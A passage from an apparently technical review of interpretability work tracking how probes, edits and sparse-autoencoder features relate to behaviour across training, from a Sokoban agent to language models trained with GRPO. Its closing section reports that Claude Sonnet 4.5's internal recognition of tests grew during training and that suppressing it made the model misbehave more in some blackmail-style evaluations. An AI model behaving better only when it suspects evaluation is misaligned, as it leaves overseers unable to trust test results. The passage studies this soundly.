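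*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) applied this to a language model trained by reinforcement learning, using 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. With the other board's activations copied in at layer 25 of 28, the model chose that board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a swap and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same swap at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing.

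A swap transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that place, so its interpretation depends on how closely the boards match. A swap close to the output may only transfer the chosen move and show little about how the network chose it. The null results at earlier layers apply only to the position the experimenters edited, and the relevant information may have been elsewhere in those layers.

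### Other reasons why an edit may do nothing

Probe scores are a poor guide to which layer to edit. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) cites work in which steering a language model's representation of its user required edits beyond the layer where probes did best. An edit may also cover too few directions. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), editing a single probe direction had no more effect than editing a random one, but editing eight at once changed the model's type of behaviour in 14 of 57 cases of one kind.

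*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested an edit in a condition where the measured response never occurred, so the experiment could have detected an increase but not a decrease. The study also raises the possibility that an edit helps in half the trials and hurts in the other half, leaving the average unchanged.

A null result may also come from a broken method. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set a check in advance for its steering experiment and drew no conclusion in either direction when the experiment failed that check. Successfully editing a quantity that the network certainly uses would make a null result elsewhere much more informative.

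An agent's actions change what it sees next, so the experimenter should let the episode continue after an edit. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that judging an edit by a single output can miss its effect on later play.

### Making a Sokoban agent take the longer route

Bush and colleagues did this with their Sokoban agent. Its network applies three recurrent layers three times before every move and has no separate search procedure. They probed the network for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which a box will next leave that square.

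Probes could read both. Second-layer probes had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four box directions. A probe on the raw contents of the same square scored 0.31 for "right" and zero for the other three. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input helped the raw-board probe much more than the others, so the network apparently stores each square's part of the plan at that square.

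For the edits, the researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each kind. Without edits, the agent takes the short route.

At every step, the researchers added the probe's "never" direction at the squares along the short way. They also added the direction leading into the long way at its first square, or at the box's starting square, until the agent or the box had moved as intended. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long way. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five trained probes and five random ones of similar length.

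| Layer | Agent's path, probe direction (%) | Agent's path, random (%) | Box's route, probe direction (%) | Box's route, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits to the agent's path succeeded surprisingly often, and the standard deviations of their success rates were between 33 and 38 points. Some random vectors must therefore have worked on most levels and others on hardly any. One possible reason is that any unusual signal along the short path can deter the agent from taking it. The probe directions still did far better, most clearly for box routes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked. Probes read box routes best in the second layer, so here too the layer where probes were most accurate was different from the layer where edits worked best.

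Solving the level is a demanding criterion, because an agent that the intervention has merely disrupted will seldom finish a puzzle. It is also close to a standard for plans that *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) attributes to Hanna and Ameisen, under which an edit must change both the future event and the steps that prepare for it. To push a box the long way, for example, the agent must first walk to the correct side of it. In the examples that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the route decoded after four steps also changed.

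In further experiments, success fell when the edit was too weak or too strong. Leaving out the "never" directions also reduced success, much more for the agent's path than for box routes. The researchers suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and plans box routes in a different way.

The researchers also tried to make the agent play better. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent made this mistake every time, but it solved most of the levels if the researchers first made it stand still for a few steps. In similar levels with longer corridors, it needed more idle steps. Adding the direction for "the agent will step into the corridor", or for "this box will go aside", let it solve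 levels without the extra time.

Damage alone would rarely turn failure into success, so this result is strong evidence that the edits worked as intended. The comparison with random directions is still needed, because a random edit that delayed the agent's moves could also help by giving it more time to compute. Edits to the first box's direction were no better than random in the second layer but much more effective in the third. Edits to the agent's own path worked very well in the second layer.

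### What the fifty checkpoints add

Bush and colleagues also compared the plan with behaviour at fifty checkpoints from the first 50 million training moves. At each one, they measured the probes' macro F1 and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved after standing still for five steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. The researchers infer that the agent uses these representations to plan, because its ability to benefit from extra time emerged along with them.

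This inference is weaker than the one from the edits. The F1 score can rise merely because the agent's own moves, which serve as the labels, become more predictable. The behavioural measure also depends on general skill, since an agent that can barely push a box gains nothing from time to think.

The way extra levels are counted may add to the problem. An appendix describes them as levels that the agent fails without idle steps and solves with them, so levels that it solves only *without* idle steps aren't subtracted. If idle steps were useless but randomly changed the outcome of each level, the measure would still rise with skill. An agent that solves 5 per cent of levels would gain about 5 per cent, and one that solves half would gain 25 per cent.

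In a second, more specific comparison, the researchers measured how much the decoded plan improved between the first and last of 15 rounds of computation while the agent stood still. Checkpoints with larger improvements also gained more levels. The first-round and last-round F1 scores both use the same agent's moves as labels, which removes some of the effect of predictability but not all of it, because a plan for erratic moves has little room to improve.

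The conclusion that the agent uses its plans therefore depends on the edits, which Bush and colleagues report only for the fully trained agent. For the earlier checkpoints, their appendix on training gives probe scores and the effects of idle steps, but no interventions. The study shows that the finished agent acts on these representations, but not whether it already did so after 10 or 20 million moves.

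The correlation may also not last beyond the first 50 million moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design for longer and tracked the benefit of eight idle steps. Most of the benefit appeared within 70 million training steps. After about 200 million, it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network had learned when to take time to think without being forced to idle. If so, an agent's gain from idle steps can fall while its planning improves.

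### Edits on ordinary hard levels

Levels built around a single fork make an edit's effect easy to see, but they are simpler than most Sokoban puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues edited their network at 24,000 points in hard levels that people had not designed for the purpose. Simply adding the probe's direction was not precise enough there, so they looked for the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α:

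g′ = g + (w / ‖w‖²) × max(0, α − w · g).

If w = (3, 4), the current score is 5 and α is 30, the edit adds (3, 4) and the new score is 30. If the score is already above 30, the edit leaves it unchanged. The intervention also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

| Probe | F1 (%) | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
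| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |

The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions works without obviously trapping the box. A random edit would also get three chances under this rule, so the figure needs a random baseline scored the same way. The average is lower partly because the network often did not push a box where it would get stuck.

The agent's direction could be decoded from the network, but editing it had little effect, whereas Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's path worked in over 90 per cent of their levels. The two edits were quite different. Bush and colleagues marked every square of the short path as "never" throughout the episode, and their success rate fell sharply when they did not. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the agent stood, so the rest of the plan still contradicted the edit. When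 they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

### How the network builds and reads a route

Editing a plan shows that it affects behaviour, but not how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this process in the network from the 2024 study. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one activation for every square of the board. Of the 96 channels, 59 represent future movements. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

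The network builds a route in several stages:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board switch on a few squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner, so that routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it.
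4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
5. Further channels copy the box's route into a path for the agent, pick out the move at the agent's present square and pass it to the output.

The researchers used interventions to test several of these stages. For stage 3, they looked for cases in which a planned square suddenly lost more than half of its activity next to a square with negative activity. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85 per cent of cases in channels for distant moves and 49 per cent in channels for imminent ones. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the competing channels left both routes active.

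They also made the network choose a route of 13 squares over one of 7 by starting it with both routes partly drawn, each missing two squares. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, and it doesn't compare their lengths. A probe could decode route length correctly without revealing how the network chooses.

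To test whether the 59 movement channels store the plan, the researchers erased the values these channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when they erased the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen movement channels lowered it by 41 per cent, so the larger number of channels explains only part of the difference. Several channels represent each direction, so the remaining ones can presumably compensate for some of those erased.

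Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along the probes' directions, at least for the agent's movements, where the success rate was 53 per cent, against 21 per cent with the probe. For box movements the rates were 86 and 83 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The two sets of edits used different samples of play. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes mix channels that drive behaviour with others that merely correlate with it. The results for the agent's movements fit this explanation well.

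This analysis offers a way to follow a mechanism through training without probes. At each checkpoint, the researchers averaged the weights that connect each direction's channels to themselves (s) and to the channels of other directions (c), and calculated

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|).

The value is 1 when every direction supports itself and suppresses the others. It rose from −1 to 1 between about 10 and 19 million steps of a 2-billion-step run. This jump makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because the formula depends mainly on the signs of the weights. The value is already 1 when s = 0.001 and c = −0.001, but the weights kept growing to about 0.5 and −0.2. The weights don't depend on which boards the agent visits or how predictable its moves are, so they are useful alongside a probe score, but they don't show when the competition between routes began to affect the agent's moves.

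Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and connections, and most showed the same pattern of mutual suppression. The finding therefore isn't specific to one training run, though it may depend on the network's design, which gives every square its own activations.

### Readable early, without a measurable effect

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, edited a series of checkpoints from Pythia language models, which were trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, without reinforcement learning. Xun used six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. Four families of short tasks tested whether a model gave the right answer under conditions such as distracting cues.

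At every checkpoint, Xun fitted a probe for the target variable, added the probe's direction at one place in the network, and measured the change in the answer's score relative to its strongest rival. For comparison, Xun also made edits of the same size in random directions. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards in all six models. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the AUC of the answer score rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training.

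The effect of the edits stayed within the random range in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four edits in the first 2,000 steps made the right answer less likely, and one at step 8,000 made it more likely. With a threshold of two standard deviations, chance alone would produce about two exceptions. Xun concludes that models represent the variable long before they act on it.

Xun chose the weakest kind of edit, a single direction at a single place, arguing that a direction that is good for reading a variable should also pass this simplest test of changing it. Stronger versions of the same edit also had no effect, so the problem was probably not that the edit was too small. But the models may have used the variable at another layer, along another direction or in several places at once. The measurements were also noisy. In the two largest models, the typical effect of a random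 edit was about 0.03, while no probe edit in any model had an effect larger than 0.016.

The standard edit had a length of 1 at every checkpoint, although the scale of the activations changed. In the largest model, the typical activity along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so the edit was 26 times as large as this activity at first and less than half as large at the end. Xun also reports the effect as a share of this activity, which shrinks as the activity grows even if the effect stays the same.

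The probes were nearly perfect after 1,000 steps at every model size, so the variable may be available from the wording of the prompt with almost no processing. A probe could then succeed by detecting a difference in format, and there would be little reason to expect an edit along its direction to change the answer. A probe on an untrained model, or on the words alone, would help to settle this. Because the probes were already at their maximum at the first checkpoint, no effect on behaviour could have appeared before probe accuracy peaked.

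Xun shows that how well a probe can decode a representation and how much effect editing it has can differ greatly throughout training. Whether an agent's plans also go through a long period in which probes can decode them but the agent does not use them is a separate question, and the Sokoban agent is a good case for testing this.

### A third curve, for causal effect

Bush and colleagues' edits and their checkpoints could be combined into a single experiment. At each checkpoint, the researcher would apply the same kind of edit on the same levels and calculate

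E = success with the probe's direction − success with random directions.

Plotting E against training time gives a causal-effect curve that can be compared with the performance and representation curves. The published results for the finished agent give the last point on this curve. In the third layer, E is 71 percentage points for the agent's path and about 77 for box routes.

At early checkpoints, a weak agent can't finish the level by either route, so the outcome should be which way it turns at the fork or which way it first pushes the box. The researcher also needs to record its choices without any edit, since it may often take the long way unprompted. She has to refit the probes at each checkpoint and scale each edit to the usual variation along its direction, so that edit sizes are comparable across checkpoints. She should test edits with the wrong content as well as random ones. A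 null result at an early checkpoint would be stronger evidence that the agent doesn't use the representation if another edit, such as one to the channels that pass the next move to the output, still changed its behavior there.

If E rose together with the probe score in several training runs, the agent would have begun to act on its plans about as soon as probes could detect them. If E stayed near zero for ten million moves after the probe score rose, the agent would not have used its plans at first, and the early rise in the probe score could not explain the early gains in play. If E stopped rising while the agent kept solving more levels, the later gains might come from better plans or from something else, but not from plans having more influence on moves.

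The corridor levels allow a more direct test of whether poor plans hold an early agent back. The researcher could take a checkpoint from 10 million moves, write in the step it fails to plan, and count how many more levels it solves than with random edits. A large gain would mean the agent could already carry out a good plan and lacked only the plan.

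## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A Sokoban agent starts from random weights, so anything its activations encode beyond what an untrained network encodes must come from its training. But a language model has already been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text before reinforcement learning begins. It is already capable at step zero, and probes for many quantities may already score close to their maximum. Its accuracy can then rise because existing representations gain more influence over what it writes, while probe scores barely change.

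The earlier vocabulary carries over. The text so far is the observation, each new token is an action and a complete answer is an episode. On a maths problem, a program typically gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Many researchers use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

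where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely. If every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from a problem until it happens to solve it.

### Decodable information can go out of use

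Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, measured separately whether a network still encodes a piece of information and whether it still acts on that information. They pretrained small networks on streams of tokens from a hidden process with two parts. Both parts help to predict later tokens, so the networks learned to track both. The researchers then trained the networks further on a task whose reward depends only on the first part. To measure use of the second part, they recorded how much a network's choice changed between histories that differ only in that part.

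Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy reached the same reward as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a network to imitate given answers. After reinforcement learning, the network's choices depended on the second part as strongly as before. After supervised fine-tuning, this dependence had fallen to 15 per cent of its original strength, although a probe for the information that affects the next token kept 98 per cent of its original score. Neither the reward nor the probe score would have revealed this fall in dependence.

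The penalty explains the difference. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(q(a)/β),

where π₀ is the pretrained policy and q(a) is the expected reward of token a. If two tokens earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels from their ratio. A network that chose one of them three times as often as the other will keep doing so. In these worlds, the pretrained preference among equally rewarded tokens depended on the second part, so the penalty made the network go on using it. Without the penalty, small networks trained by GRPO settled on one token among those with equal reward, whatever the history. Two Qwen language models went the other way and exaggerated their original preferences.

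Information can also account for less of the variation in a network's activations and still be recoverable by a probe. In 172 runs, the second part's share of that variation fell below a tenth of its original value, but in 153 of those runs the probe kept at least 90 per cent of its score. A study that tracks the strength of features could therefore record a large drop when the network has lost almost none of the information.

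### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Du and colleagues followed features this way, using the shared sparse autoencoder described earlier. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They trained it with GRPO on maths problems and saved it every 50 steps from 0 to 600. The model earned a reward only if it gave the right number inside a required wrapper, such as an answer tag. They trained one autoencoder for each layer studied, on pooled activations from the last token of each prompt. The main autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at a time. To interpret the features that changed most, they looked for the generated tokens on which those features fired most strongly.

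Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew are active on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of reasoning steps, while those that shrank are active on connecting text and on the people, objects and units in a problem. The largest change was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, which is close to the output.

About 86 per cent of the growth happened within the first 50 steps. The researchers saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps, so they cannot tell whether the features or the accuracy changed first during that period. They also picked out features whose activity rose with the reward, with rank correlations as high as 0.93. These correlations are weak evidence because the researchers had 12,288 features to choose from and only 13 checkpoints, all from one run.

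Accuracy improved mainly because the model learned to put its answers in the required format. Du and colleagues scored each answer once under the reward's rule, which requires that format, and once ignoring format. After 600 steps, accuracy had risen from 0.050 to 0.175 under the reward's rule, but only from 0.275 to 0.308 when format was ignored. The confidence intervals imply about 120 test problems, so the second gain is about four more problems solved.

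The plateau in this run came from a falling learning rate. When training continued for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy regardless of format rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and the share of answers with a wrapper reached 0.983. The model's mathematics therefore improved more slowly than its formatting.

Pooling the checkpoints should also make new features visible, because a feature created by training would be inactive at step zero and active later. Du and colleagues describe planting artificial features to test this, but report no results. Their main experiment is weak evidence that no new features appeared, because the autoencoder left more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained and was applied only to the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason.

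### Steering the base model towards the trained one

To test whether the features that grew could cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added those features' directions to the base model's layer 27 activations as it generated text. They tried four strengths, and the table shows the results for the best one.

| Model | Correct, with wrapper | Correct, any format | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
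| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. The figures in the table put the recovery slightly above 100 per cent, but with 120 problems, the difference between the steered and trained models could easily be due to chance. Steering in random directions did not produce the same peak, and at twice the best steering strength the model solved no problems in the required format.

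The experiment shows that the base model could already do most of what was rewarded and that simple steering was enough to elicit it. It doesn't show that the trained model improves in the same way, since steering applies a constant push throughout the answer, whereas the trained model activates these features at particular places. Very different methods can also produce similar scores. When Du and colleagues put a few worked examples in the base model's prompt, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the 0.760 that the trained model scored without examples.

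Removing features from the trained model is a better test of what it depends on. When Du and colleagues removed a separate set of features that they had linked to arithmetic, accuracy on GSM8K, regardless of format, fell from 0.358 to 0.242. Removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. Setting the arithmetic features high in the base model recovered only 0.06 of the gain of about 0.34 from training. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote, but they faded in the base model. The trained model evidently depends on them, but it may also depend on other changes that keep them active at the right moments. Removing them from the base model too would show whether training had increased the model's dependence on them.

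Sampling gives further evidence that much of the skill was present before reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a related base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but solved after reinforcement learning. With 64 random attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, and on average 23.5 per cent of its attempts succeeded. At least on these problems, training made solutions that the base model could already produce more likely. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning changed the distribution of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

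### Comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

If reinforcement learning mostly adjusts existing features, other kinds of training might change a model more. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned by GRPO from whether its final answers were right, and the other learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate a larger model's full solutions. Reinforcement learning helped more than fine-tuning outside mathematics. With Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 78.5 to 89.5 per cent after reinforcement learning but fell to 51.8 per cent after fine-tuning.

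The researchers compared the models with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two models at once. The models share one set of features, but each feature has a separate direction, d, for rebuilding each model's activations. The ratio

‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

is 0.5 if the feature matters equally to both models and close to 1 if it belongs almost entirely to the trained one. Fine-tuning produced many features with ratios above 0.8, and reinforcement learning produced few.

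Shi and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of training, but the learning rate for fine-tuning was also 50 times as high. The source of the fine-tuning solutions may matter too. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found no new features after fine-tuning a model on solutions from the teacher they later used to train it further. They also warn that a common way of forcing crosscoder features to be sparse, which Shi and colleagues used, can make shared features look specific to one model.

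Yu and colleagues' results support the view that reinforcement learning adjusts existing features. One of their comparisons included a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. No feature belonged mainly to the trained version, but some fired at quite different rates in the two models. A feature for "Wait" fired 34 per cent less often after training, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 52 per cent more often. A probe could find the same features in both models but miss this change in how often they fire.

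Shi and colleagues also compared five checkpoints from each kind of training by listing the 50 features most specific to the trained model at each checkpoint. The lists stayed similar during fine-tuning but changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next during reinforcement learning. These changes may come from the method rather than from reinforcement learning repeatedly replacing features. The researchers trained a new crosscoder for every checkpoint, so the same feature number may not refer to the same feature each time. If nearly all ratios are close to 0.5, small errors can also reshuffle the top 50.

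### Testing the features behind wider gains

To test for causation, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained by reinforcement learning got right. They kept only the features that were more active in the trained model on these questions in all five non-mathematical tasks. This left 50 features for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the selected questions, depending on the model and task. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5 to 55.6 per cent.

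These numbers look stronger than they are because of how the researchers chose the questions. The base model starts at zero and the trained model at a perfect score, so an edit can only raise the base model's score and lower the trained model's. On OpenBookQA, where each question has four options, picking answers at random would correct 25 per cent of the base model's errors. Amplifying the features corrected 36 per cent in one model and 12.5 per cent in the other. The study reports no comparison with random features and doesn't measure how many of the base model's correct answers on other questions would become wrong.

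Yu and colleagues used a better control in a related experiment. They took the changes in feature activity that fine-tuning had caused in one model and added them to a version without that fine-tuning. Its accuracy on competition problems rose from 18.6 to 21.3 per cent. When they applied the same changes to the wrong features, accuracy was 15.9 per cent. The improvement therefore depended on which features they changed, though the experiment examined the effects of fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

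### Accuracy can rise when a coin decides the reward

All these studies compare a model before and after training, but experiments with random rewards show that the reward doesn't necessarily teach the model whatever changes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes an earlier study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Models from two other families improved little or got worse.

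One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could supply the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. If so, reinforcement learning might have made it better at recalling answers.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, reduced this possibility by generating new arithmetic problems. They gave each answer a reward of 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. Because the toss ignores the answer, the reward R carries no information about whether the answer is correct, C:

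I(R; C | question, training so far) = 0.

They applied this training, and ordinary training with correct rewards, to copies of the language model OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its pretraining. The last copy in the table was saved shortly after the developers switched to a more selective mixture of text.

| Text seen before reinforcement learning | Accuracy at start (%) | Mean gain, correct rewards (points) | Mean gain, random rewards (points) |
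|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion more, from the new mixture | 13.5 | – | 26.8 |

The last gain came mainly from four of eight runs, which reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies had a mean gain above 10 points. Random rewards are therefore an unreliable way to improve a model, although a single run can produce an impressive learning curve.

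Coin-toss rewards push a model in no consistent direction on average, but their effects can add up to a large change within one run. If the model already has a useful procedure that it seldom uses, some of these changes will make it use that procedure often. The average change in score also depends on the starting score, since a model at 13.5 per cent can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5.

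Two further experiments support the idea that the gains depend on what the model can already do. In the first, Mao and colleagues trained the last two copies in the table on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier copy gained 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively. In the second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one model's score on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23 per cent.

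To learn what a reward taught, a researcher should therefore train several more copies with random rewards and plot the same curves for them. If formatting features grow as much in those copies as in Du and colleagues' model, the growth doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers. This control would be especially useful for their model because it belongs to the Qwen2.5 family.

Even an accurate reward can strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait's average. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a certain phrase appears in 60 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. If training raises the share of correct answers to 60 per cent and changes nothing else, the share of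 all answers containing the phrase rises from 50 to 52 per cent. A feature for that phrase would rise with accuracy, even if the phrase did nothing to make the answers correct.

### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers have also followed features through the training of models they release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in September 2025, reports that the model's internal recognition of tests "grew more salient during training". These tests are invented situations that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as a series of emails meant to elicit blackmail.

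Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features that represent a situation as a test. The model then mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more, so its good behaviour in those cases had depended partly on these features. The effect was limited, since even then the model behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models. The features also explained only a small part of the variation in its behaviour between trials.

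Anthropic points out that the model need not be deceiving anyone, because recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. The card also doesn't attribute the growth of these features to a particular reward or stage of training. But if recognition of tests grows during training and improves behaviour when the model is tested, a performance curve based on such tests can rise faster than behaviour improves in ordinary use.
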